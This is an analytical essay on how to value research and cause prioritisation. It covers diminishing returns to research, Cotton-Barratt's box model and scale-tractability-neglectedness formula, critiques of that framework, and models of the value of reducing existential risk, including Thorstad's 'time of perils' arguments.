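The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bloom and colleagues calculate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate, so some value of β will fit any field. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, and add that the method doesn't account for other influences on growth, such as regulation or market structure. They also looked at inventions directly, using patents from all US firms. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, as did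 citations and breakthrough patents per dollar. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research later got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8% more.

If patents are a fair count of solved problems, this contradicts the law, under which solutions per dollar fall as total spending grows. The best defence is that the law applies to one field at a time, and inventors keep moving to new ones. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period, so the easy problems of newer industries may have hidden the depletion of older ones. But *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that returns to research rose sharply within manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, which seems to weaken this defence. The paper also found signs that new ideas were making rivals' technologies obsolete sooner, in which case part of a firm's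 gain came at its rivals' expense.

The two sides also use different measures, since Fort and colleagues count ideas per dollar while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If A in the formula above is the stock of ideas, ideas per researcher rise when β is below 1, and percentage growth per researcher falls when β is above 0. Both findings can therefore hold in a field where β is between 0 and 1, as it is for semiconductors. They cannot both hold for the whole economy if β is 3.4, unless patents are a poor measure of ideas or something besides ideas has been slowing growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short notice of the study by Bloom and colleagues, asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues write that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

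Research productivity can also fall for reasons other than harder problems. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used American earnings data to estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. This decline in ability should stop once the share of workers in research stops rising. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, found that research equipment and researchers complement each other, so a field that hires people faster than it equips them will get less from each researcher, even if its problems are no harder than before. Some researchers may also be duplicating each other's work. Bloom and colleagues leave duplication out of their main estimates, but argue that allowing for it would change only the size of the decline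 in productivity.

A funder needs to know which of these causes applies, because the best timing of spending depends on it. If earlier researchers have solved the easy problems, later work will be less productive however slowly the field grows. If returns are falling because of duplication or a rush of less able recruits, the same money could achieve more when spread over a longer period. A funder cannot distinguish these cases by looking at total spending and total output over time, since both usually rise together.

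### Whether AI safety meets the premises

AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, has many problems of very different kinds, but it is less clear that their benefits are separate enough to add up. A better test for dangerous behaviour may be useful by itself, but a safeguard that needs five components may be of little use with only four. Many projects also rely on the same guesses about how future systems will work. A wrong guess could make them all fail together, so having many projects would do little to smooth the returns. And if one discovery, such as a reliable way to give an AI system the intended goals, matters far more than all the others, the field does not meet the premise about heavy tails, and the single-problem model would be the better guide.

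The field is also young. Cotton-Barratt expected returns early in a field to be higher than the law predicts, which agrees with Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern. There is a similar hint in the medical data, where cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity fell, from more than eight years of life saved (per 100,000 people) for each published clinical trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. None of this is strong evidence about AI safety, but it suggests that the law would overstate how quickly extra work there loses its value. If total resources grow tenfold, marginal value falls to 10% of its earlier level under the law, and to 32% under a square-root law.

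A young field also has uncertain boundaries, and the answer depends on which past work is counted. Suppose a field has spent £100 million of its own and is about to spend another £100 million. If only its own spending counts, marginal value will fall by half under the law. If £400 million of earlier computer science work also helped with the same problems, the total rises only from £500 million to £600 million, and marginal value falls by 17%.

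## Scale, tractability and neglectedness as a formula

The box model gives the chance of solving a problem, but a funder also has to decide what a solution is worth. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, combined the two in a post for the Future of Humanity Institute. A solution usually goes on producing benefits for as long as people use it, so he counted the value of extra work as the value of getting those benefits sooner. (He set aside one-off cases, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message.)

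### One funder, this year or next

Suppose first that a problem has only one funder, who can spend an extra pound on research this year or keep it and spend it next year. By the end of next year the total amount of research is the same either way, so only the difference in the meantime matters. If the funder has spent z so far, the extra pound raises the chance of having a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant for the problem. If B is the benefit of having the solution this year rather than next, spending the pound now is worth

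kB/z

A pound that waits earns the real interest rate, i. The funder should spend more now whenever kB/z is above i. The two are equal when total spending reaches

z = kB/i

In the box model k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y.

For example, suppose a funder has spent £10 million on a problem whose solution would be worth £30 million a year, and expects a 50% chance of solving it by the time total spending reaches 1,000 times the present amount. Then k is 0.5/ln(1,000), or 0.072. Spending another £1 million this year raises the chance of a solution by 0.72 percentage points, which is worth about £217,000, while a year's interest on that £1 million at 3% would be £30,000. If k stayed the same, the funder should keep spending until the total reached £72 million, or 2.4 times the yearly benefit.

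For the same beliefs and interest rate, Cotton-Barratt gave a total of about twice the yearly benefit. He had rounded k from 1/13.8 to 1/15, which gives 2.2. His other example assumed a two-thirds chance of success by the time the total reaches 100 times its present level. He gave about four times the yearly benefit for this case, but the exact figure is 4.8. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty about B.

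Comparing this year with next year is enough only if the value of extra research has a single peak over time. The funder must also be able to move research freely between years. Cotton-Barratt accepted that labour is harder to move this way than money, and that a real funder often draws on a limited pool of people willing to do the work.

He then noticed that kB/z has the same parts as the checklist that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were using. B is the scale of the problem, 1/z is its neglectedness, and k is its tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the checklist, so he took the match as some evidence that it was sound. That evidence seems fairly weak, because any estimate of expected value contains a benefit, and the 1/z comes from the assumption that nobody knows how hard the problem is to within a factor of ten. The more useful result was k, because until then it hadn't been clear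 how to put a number on tractability.

### When other people are also paying

A donor is rarely a problem's only funder, so Cotton-Barratt's second version assumes that other people will spend R(n) on the problem in year n. If they would have found the solution in that year, a donor's extra pound today saves them a pound of work and brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) of a year. The pound's expected value is therefore the sum, over all future years, of the chance of a solution in that year multiplied by B/R(n).

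To turn this into something usable, he assumed that other people's spending grows at a constant rate, and that a year's benefit has the same present value whenever it comes (roughly true if a discovery's value grows with the economy). The box model then gives the same chance of success every year until total spending reaches y. He also assumed that other funders take no notice of what the donor does, which he called unresponsive funding. The result is approximately

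pB / (R(0) · ln(y/z))

where R(0) is this year's spending by everyone. The growth rate has dropped out. For a given level of current spending, faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also means that the donor's pound will save a smaller fraction of a year's work, and the two effects cancel.

Cotton-Barratt recommended this formula for quick estimates and tried it on nuclear fusion. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by 100 times the present total. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an extra dollar produces

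0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6) ≈ $22

of benefit to society. He did not claim that his inputs were well researched. He thought the answer was high enough to suggest that society might be spending far too little on fusion, and to justify a more careful calculation.

The extra dollar has a second benefit. When the solution arrives, other funders have a dollar left over that they would otherwise have spent on the problem. If they would use it 80% as well as the donor, and the growth and interest rates are both 3%, this adds about nine cents in the fusion example. Cotton-Barratt thought this benefit would rarely change an answer by more than a factor of two, and would matter most for problems that people expect to solve soon.

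If B and annual spending both grow at the interest rate, a single funder should spend about kB a year. For fusion this is $109 billion, 22 times the $5 billion in the example. The single-funder formula gives the total that society ought to spend, while the closely related formula for many funders gives the value of one more dollar at the present level of spending.

### Why tractability may matter less

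Cotton-Barratt argued that tractability usually affects the answer less than scale or neglectedness does. This is helpful because tractability also involves the most guesswork. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the fusion estimate.

| Change to the fusion example | Benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| Even chance of success only by 10,000 times present spending | $11 |
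| Even chance only by a million times present spending | $7 |
| Yearly benefit 100 times smaller | $0.22 |
| Annual spending 100 times larger | $0.22 |
| Chance of success 100 times smaller | $0.22 |

Making the problem 10,000 times harder cuts the benefit only by a factor of three, because the benefit depends on the logarithm of the difficulty. The last row shows the limit of this argument, which is that tractability also depends on p, and p is not inside a logarithm. Nobody should fund a perpetual motion machine, however neglected the subject is, because p is nearly zero. Cotton-Barratt added a third component for problems to which the box model doesn't apply. For example, sending people to other stars may eventually be possible, but it is certain to need far more money than anyone has spent so far, so the next pound has almost no chance of achieving it. His claim covers only problems that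 are plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy.

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa made a stronger version of the argument. He imagined someone who accepts that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B but still wants to put significant resources into B because it might be 100 times more tractable, and he thought this person was making a very strong claim. His baseline was a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. (Cotton-Barratt's example of a two-thirds chance by 100 times present spending gives the same figure.) If a problem were ten times more tractable than that, one doubling would be almost certain to solve it, and few such opportunities are left. If it were ten times less tractable, 1,000 times the present resources would have only a 10% chance of solving it. Kwa thought humanity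 would do much better than that on most soluble problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an open question in mathematics.

He allowed three kinds of exception. Returns may be far from logarithmic, as when someone pays to have a pile of rubbish hauled away and each pound spent removes as much as the last. The problem may be impossible to solve even in theory. Or nobody may know how to start on it, which is why physicists don't work on teleportation.

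These exceptions cover more cases than they seem to. One reader of Kwa's post had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as an area for donors and rejected it because there was no organization to fund. The reader suspected that extreme neglect often means something is blocking progress. Another forum reader guessed that attempts to influence the very long-term course of human culture vary in tractability by at least a factor of a million, since many have less than a one in a million chance of solving even a tenth of the problem. Philanthropists choosing among well-studied health programmes can probably rely on the 100-fold range, but people who work on existential risk often can't tell whether their problem is an exception.

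The range also depends on where one problem ends and another begins. A commenter imagined a researcher who will solve AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the intended goals, after 20 years of work. The researcher's work today is work on alignment, but it is also work on a small sub-problem that will be finished tomorrow. It has the same value under either description, but alignment is vastly more important than the sub-problem, so the sub-problem must be vastly more tractable. Kwa replied that anyone who knows the work will take 20 years is no longer in the state of ignorance that his argument assumes.

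### A version that is true by definition

Two years after the FHI post, Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Prospecting for gold*, presented the three factors again without the box model. The talk compares doing good to mining for gold. If V is the value produced, s is the share of the problem solved, and z is the total work so far, the value of a little extra work is

dV/dz = (dV/ds) × (ds / (dz/z)) × (1/z)

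The first term, scale, is the good done by solving a little more of the problem. The second, tractability, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in work would solve. The third is neglectedness, which Cotton-Barratt preferred to call "uncrowdedness" because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources. The added terms cancel, and he described the step as "mathematically trivial", but he thought it worth doing because the three pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole.

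This is the version that spread, including to 80,000 Hours, whose *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls tractability "solvability" and defines it as the share of the remaining problem that a doubling of direct effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* presents this as a replacement for an earlier qualitative score. The charity scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. For example, a problem scores 14 for scale if solving it would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, 8 for neglectedness if 100 people work on it full time, and 6 for solvability if doubling their number would solve a tenth of it. The total is 28, which corresponds to each extra person reducing the risk by 0.001 percentage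 points. 80,000 Hours calls such absolute figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores only to compare problems.

The two versions make very different claims, though they look alike. The one whose units cancel holds for any problem whose returns follow a smooth curve, because tractability can take a different value at every level of spending. Suppose £100 million would solve a problem worth 1,000 units and each pound solves as much of it as the last, so that every extra £1 million is worth 10 units. Raising spending by 1% solves 0.01% of the problem when the total is £1 million (an extra £10,000) and 0.5% when the total is £50 million (an extra £500,000). Between those two levels, neglectedness falls by a factor of 50 and tractability rises by the same factor, so the value of the next pound doesn't change.

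A donor who measured tractability when spending was £1 million and treated it as fixed would expect an extra million to be worth only 0.2 units by the time spending reached £50 million. That donor would be assuming logarithmic returns without a reason, because progress must be logarithmic if scale and tractability stay constant as resources grow. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, the May 2024 forum post that recommended "moderate fatalism", explains that the definitions alone contain no information about the prospects for future work. The FHI derivation gives a reason to expect logarithmic progress on problems of unknown difficulty, but that reason could turn out to be wrong in a particular case. 80,000 Hours says that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so it is making the empirical claim as well.

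Neither version of the formula, by itself, ranks problems by how much the world should spend on them in total. In his talk, Cotton-Barratt imagines one site with a little gold that is easy to reach and another with much more that is harder to reach. The first miner should go to the small site and the next ten to the large one. He uses this to explain how someone could say climate change is not a high priority without thinking the world should ignore it. Many people already work on it, so one more may add little, even if the world should be doing more.

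### Whether the three factors are worth separating

John Halstead, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, questioned the need to calculate all three factors. People sometimes define tractability as the share of a problem that an extra pound would solve. Scale and tractability then give the value of the pound without neglectedness. The definition based on a percentage increase avoids this difficulty, but Halstead thought that anyone who could fill in all three numbers could work out what an extra million would achieve, and could have estimated that directly. A reader of *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, an earlier forum post, had complained that splitting an estimate into three and recombining it loses information at each step.

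One of Halstead's examples comes from the development economist Lant Pritchett. All the world's economists might cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over 50 years. China's change of economic policy produced perhaps $14 trillion of extra output. If 50 years of economics raised the probability of that change by only four percentage points, the profession would have returned about $1.87 for each dollar spent. A well-regarded programme of direct aid returned $1.72. The comparison doesn't require estimating the total value of economic growth or asking whether economics is neglected.

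One reader replied that direct estimates are sometimes harder. This reader would struggle to estimate how much good $1,000 does in AI safety, but could at least try to estimate how good solving the problem would be, how much of it doubling the effort would solve, and how much people spend on it now. Another commenter didn't see the difference, since both methods require some idea of how much money it would take to solve the problem.

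The dispute seems to depend on whether returns are logarithmic. If they are, a donor can look up present spending and guess k from a rough range of difficulty, without knowing what the next $1,000 would buy. Neglectedness then gives the donor new information. If the donor has no reason to expect logarithmic returns, they need other knowledge of the field to estimate what share of the problem a doubling of spending would solve. Someone with that knowledge can usually estimate the value of the next $1,000 as well, so Halstead's objection looks right.

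Halstead still saw a use for the factors. He suggested ranking problems first by scale relative to the resources they receive, and then asking whether anything else, such as political opposition or the need for coordination, could overturn the ranking. The philosopher Michael Plant objected that a problem with no resources would get an infinite score. A donor could pick one poor person whom nobody is helping, call helping that person a cause, and rank it above helping the poor in general, although by assumption it does no more good per pound. Someone who replied to Plant thought this was the kind of edge case that economists tolerate in other measures. Cotton-Barratt's formula also becomes infinite when z is zero, but the box model doesn't apply there, since it gives no chance of success until spending reaches the bottom of the box. As a cruder safeguard, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem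 gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

### Causes and the solutions to them

Plant's main criticism concerned what people evaluate when they score a cause. Effective altruists usually describe two steps, first choosing a cause and then comparing interventions within it. Plant replied that a cause is a problem and an intervention is a solution, and that money does good only through particular solutions. A donor can judge a problem as a whole only by making a claim about all its solutions. This is sometimes possible, such as when no solution would work, when other people are about to solve the problem anyway, or when the problem is too small for any solution to be worth the effort. The remaining problems need numbers, and Plant could not see where a donor would get them except from the best solutions the donor knows about.

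He accepted that the method was not deeply mistaken but thought it gave people false confidence. Someone who gives a cause a low score because they have overlooked a good solution will stop looking there, and so is unlikely to find it. Similarly, a tourist who rules out a whole country without studying its towns may miss one worth visiting.

The box model is a partial answer to his question about the numbers. Cotton-Barratt designed it for problems of unknown difficulty, where a donor can get the numbers from a distribution over possible difficulties without listing candidate solutions. Once there are specific projects to compare, though, a rough distribution is a poor substitute for examining them. 80,000 Hours' instructions for scoring solvability fit Plant's description well, because they tell the user to find the best interventions and estimate how much each could achieve and how likely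 it is to succeed.

How a cause is defined can also distort its score. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does within global health, and that a motivated person could define a problem to get the answer they wanted. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum showed that Kwa's argument can instead favor broad definitions. Suppose a campaign plans to vaccinate 100 people, and its supporters redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem's scale rises about a thousandfold, while its neglectedness hardly changes because nobody is spending anything on the war zone. If the supporters assume that tractability never varies by more than a factor of 100, the campaign now looks at least ten times better, though the money would still go to the same 100 people. Their mistake is to assume typical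 tractability for a problem that they deliberately expanded to include people nobody can help.

A similar error occurs when people measure scale broadly and neglectedness narrowly. For example, someone might estimate the value of better government decisions but count only the few people who describe their work as improving institutional decision-making, leaving out everyone else who makes governments more competent. 80,000 Hours also counts only direct effort, but it tries to correct for this in the solvability score. In its example, few people work directly on ageing, but much other biomedical research helps, so doubling the direct effort would speed up progress less than the field's small size suggests.

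### Lumpy problems, scarce skills and funders who react

For some problems, nearly all the benefit comes at the end. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* compares giving cash to very poor people, where each step is worth about as much as the last, with building a railway, which is useless until it is finished. For the railway, the scale term is zero until the last stretch if progress means the share of the work done, and tractability is zero until then if progress means the share of the benefit achieved. The terms still multiply correctly under either definition, but anyone who considered only the effect of the next pound would never start building. The author recommends estimating the value of a complete solution and the chance that the extra effort makes the difference. Cotton-Barratt's model does this for problems of unknown difficulty, so the objection is more serious for the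 version with cancelling units than for his.

The same post describes another mistake that a user of either version can make. Someone flips a coin to choose between two puzzles and offers a prize for solving whichever comes up. One puzzle pays $1,000, but the solver has only a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1, with a 99% chance. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance is about 50%, so multiplying the averages gives about $250 as the value of the hour. (The post's own figures are ten times too high.) The hour is actually worth about $1, because the large prize comes only with the hard puzzle. Multiplying separate best guesses for scale and tractability similarly overestimates the value of working on a problem if the problem would matter most in the cases where it is hardest to solve.

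The formulas also treat all resources as interchangeable. Cotton-Barratt's z is a single total, although a research field needs money, people and several kinds of skill. When a problem has several kinds of resources, 80,000 Hours scores it by whichever is most plentiful. A field with $10 billion a year and only 1,000 staff therefore counts as crowded, though one more trained person may do the most good there. One reply is to consider comparative advantage. In Cotton-Barratt's talk, Hermione is better than Harry and Ron at everything, but she should leave the potions to Harry and do the research, which nobody else can do. 80,000 Hours also lets readers add points for personal fit, since the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. These adjustments help individuals choose, but they also mean that no single ranking of causes can be right for everyone, and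 that a ranking made for donors may mislead people choosing careers.

Cotton-Barratt was most uncertain about the assumption that other funders don't react. Early work may persuade others to join, or they may see that the best opportunities are gone and give less. He guessed that extra spending would not affect other funding in the very short term, might attract more in the medium term, and could displace some in the long term. He wanted data on this, and until then would use the assumption as an approximation. He also expected most of his modelling assumptions to cause errors of no more than a factor of two or three. That looks optimistic for this assumption, because in the fusion example, if other funders immediately withdrew 80 cents for every extra dollar, the benefit to fusion would fall from $22 to about $4, plus whatever good the 80 cents did elsewhere.

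The estimate can also be wrong if other funders' spending does not grow steadily, even if they ignore what the donor does. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to allow for problems that will receive much more effort in future, and it advises users to consider where resources are heading as well as where they are now. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if everyone else were about to raise their spending on fusion tenfold and then keep it growing at the old rate, an extra dollar today would be worth roughly $5 to $6. That is about a quarter of the original $22 estimate, which a donor would still get by looking only at this year's spending.

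## What it is worth to lower existential risk

Cotton-Barratt's formulas require the user to supply B, the scale of the problem. For existential risk, B is very hard to estimate because it depends on how long humanity would last if it avoided the catastrophe and how good that future would be. If the future is as large as Bostrom thought, even a minute reduction in risk may outweigh almost any other good deed. Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, described a simple model in which the value of reducing risk is "large, but not overwhelming", and used it to find the assumptions that would make that value vast. Adamczewski (2017) developed a similar model in *The expected value of the long-term future*, and Ord returned to the subject in the appendices of *The Precipice*.

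### The same gain whatever the risk

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, that each century brings the same chance r of extinction, and that nothing valuable happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = **v(1 − r)/r**

If r is one in six, Ord's estimate for the present century, the future is worth five centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

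Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century and then faces the same prospects again, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r.
3. The gain is fr × v/r, which is **fv**.

The risk cancels out because a higher r means more danger to remove but a proportionately shorter expected future for the survivors. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth a tenth of a century whether r is 20% or 0.2%, and removing it altogether is worth one century. With eight billion people alive, a tenth of a century is 80 billion years of human life, so "large" is a fair description. But an action that removes a trillionth of this century's risk is worth only about ten months of one person's life.

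In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad used the model to argue that pessimism, his term for the belief that existential risk is high, undermines the conclusion some people draw from it, that reducing the risk matters astronomically more than anything else. If an action lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, the gain in the simple model is the reduction multiplied by v/r. Removing one percentage point is then worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

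He also tried more generous versions of the model, in which later centuries are worth more. Under linear growth, the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, and under quadratic growth it is worth a hundred times as much. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in risk.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value, cut this century only | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
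| Constant value, cut in every century | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |
| Linear growth, cut this century only | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth, cut this century only | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Each change raises the value of the risk reduction, but by far more for people who think risk is low than for those who think it is high. Even an action that removed 90% of the risk in every future century would be worth only 45v to someone who started from a risk of 20% per century.

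### If the danger passes

All of this assumes that later centuries are as dangerous as the present one. The main alternative is the time of perils, a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will later fall to a lasting low level. If the risk falls to q after this century, survivors can expect v/q in place of v/r, and a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

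f·r·v/q

With f = 10%, r = 1/6 and a later risk of 0.01% per century, this comes to about 167v, compared with 0.1v for the same cut under constant risk. Here, a higher estimate of this century's risk makes the cut more valuable, because the gain is proportional to r.

The dangerous period may last longer than a century, though. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, gives the value of a cut in this century's risk when the danger lasts N centuries:

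f·v·[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r·(1 − r)^(N − 1)·v(1 − q)/q

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is at most fv. The second is the gain from reaching safety. The chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries shrinks exponentially as N grows. The table shows this for a 10% cut and a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
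|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do a lot to stay alive, because a long life probably follows. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

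If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk in each is r, the gain from reaching safety is greatest when r is 1/N. For a danger lasting five centuries, that is 20% per century. Pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it only above that level.

The more demanding requirement is that the later risk be very low, which means that no large danger can remain. Suppose that a single one-off danger accounts for ten of this century's 16.7 percentage points of risk, and that the other 6.7 points recur every century. Risk falls once the one-off danger has passed, but survivors can still expect only 15 centuries, and cutting this century's total risk by 10% is worth 0.25v.

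### Whether risk will fall

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues that the present period of high existential risk, which he calls the Precipice, cannot last, because humanity will either lower the risk or be destroyed by it. This seems right, and it means that humanity will have a long future only if the risk falls. But the argument doesn't establish how likely that is.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds all of them too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes for civilizational virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds little detail about why they would grow or how much they would reduce risk. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a single decision-maker for all of humanity would care about the safety of at most 20 times as many people as a decision-maker in one of those countries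 does now. The hypothesis requires risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Another reason comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift labour and research towards safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad ranks this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. Pessimists mostly fear new technology, and the model treats technology as an input to both consumption and safety, so its results about consumption may not apply to technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, as when a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. And the model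 assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although each country would prefer others to pay for everyone's safety.

The remaining argument is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate of total risk. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI system could probably reach settlers on Mars.

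Thorstad weakens three arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity that can manage the other risks. He says the question is too large for the paper. The omission is serious, because many pessimists expect AI to be the main danger of this century, and some of them also expect that whoever survives it will be much better able to deal with other risks.

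### A small chance of a safe future

The possibility of a time of perils can sway a funder who thinks it unlikely. Suppose the funder gives a 99% chance that risk stays at one in six forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this century. A 10% cut is then worth 0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 167v, or about 1.8v. That is 18 times the simple model's answer, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum exchange about a later version of the model, includes this objection. It also includes the point that a model with a constant risk of 1 in n per period becomes implausible when extended far beyond n periods.

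A comment under *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a parallel from climate economics, Martin Weitzman's result that when people are unsure of the right discount rate, the lowest plausible rate determines how much the distant future counts. At high rates the distant future is worth almost nothing today, so its expected value is roughly its value at the lowest rate multiplied by the chance that this rate is correct. Another passage in the discussion objects that Weitzman never justified averaging over discount factors, and Christian Gollier showed that averaging future values instead gives a different answer. That dispute about interest rates doesn't arise for survival, because the chance of being alive in a thousand centuries is the average of the chances at each possible level of risk.

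The reply seems to refute the claim that pessimists must accept modest values. But the case now depends on an unlikely scenario with an enormous payoff, and some philosophers reject decisions made on that basis. It also depends on the basis for the 1% figure. With 0.01% instead, the same calculation gives 0.12v, barely more than the simple model gives.

How one describes the value of reducing risk therefore depends on what one expects to happen afterwards. In the later essay *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord writes that acting against a near-term catastrophe can have an expected value that scales with humanity's entire long-term potential. This is compatible with "not overwhelming", despite the apparent conflict, if survivors have a good chance of reaching lasting safety.

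### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argued that some well-known estimates of the value of lowering existential risk are too high by orders of magnitude.

Thorstad first objects to treating risk over all of history as a single quantity. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because it applies to cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any point in ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million per century. Pessimists put the present risk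 about 100,000 times higher. People alive today also cannot control what later generations do. If one generation runs a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the other dangers that an action leaves in place. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without such a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. One of their three estimates of biological risk, 0.005% to 0.014% per century, gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But another danger may well kill those ten billion people first. Thorstad's corrected figures depend on total risk and on how long the cut lasts.

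| The 1% cut in biological risk applies to | Total risk of 20% per century | Total risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 |
| This century only | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

He compares these with about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes. The bottom row is probably the fairer comparison. Thorstad reads the original estimate as assuming a permanent cut in risk, but its formula multiplies a single century's risk by the whole future, which makes more sense if the cut lasts one century.

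If humanity survives this century and the risk is 20% per century, it can expect five centuries, counting this one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10,000, so the cost per year of life rises 2,000-fold. If total risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the expected number returns to 10,000 and their original estimate holds. Bostrom's calculation also works if he means this century's risk and humanity is safe afterwards. Thorstad mostly sets the time of perils hypothesis aside in this paper, so the first two mistakes he identifies look like further consequences of rejecting it. They are still worth pointing out because neither Bostrom nor Millett and Snyder-Beattie stated the assumption explicitly.

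The third mistake, which does not depend on that hypothesis, is to estimate the future population from how many people a place could support. Most estimates do this, whereas demographers ask how many children people are likely to have. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below the replacement level for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In William MacAskill's illustration, with ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years, the total is about 50 million billion.

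A shrinking population also changes the comparison between extinction and lesser disasters. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a forum post, summarizes a chapter in which Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that all future lives count equally but question whether population would recover after a catastrophe. If population always returns to the same ceiling, killing 99% of people barely changes how many live in the distant future, and extinction is far worse than any disaster that leaves enough survivors to recover. But if each generation's size depends on the last, a war that kills half of humanity also prevents about half of all later lives.

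Thorstad considers two ways fertility might recover. High-fertility groups could come to dominate the population, but their birth rates are falling too, and their children don't reliably share their preferences. Technology could make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment arrived during the decline and didn't stop it. These are good reasons not to assume a recovery, but they don't make one so unlikely that we can leave it out of an expected value calculation. A 1% chance of ten billion people per century for a million years adds a trillion expected lives, over 30 times the Geruso and Spears total.

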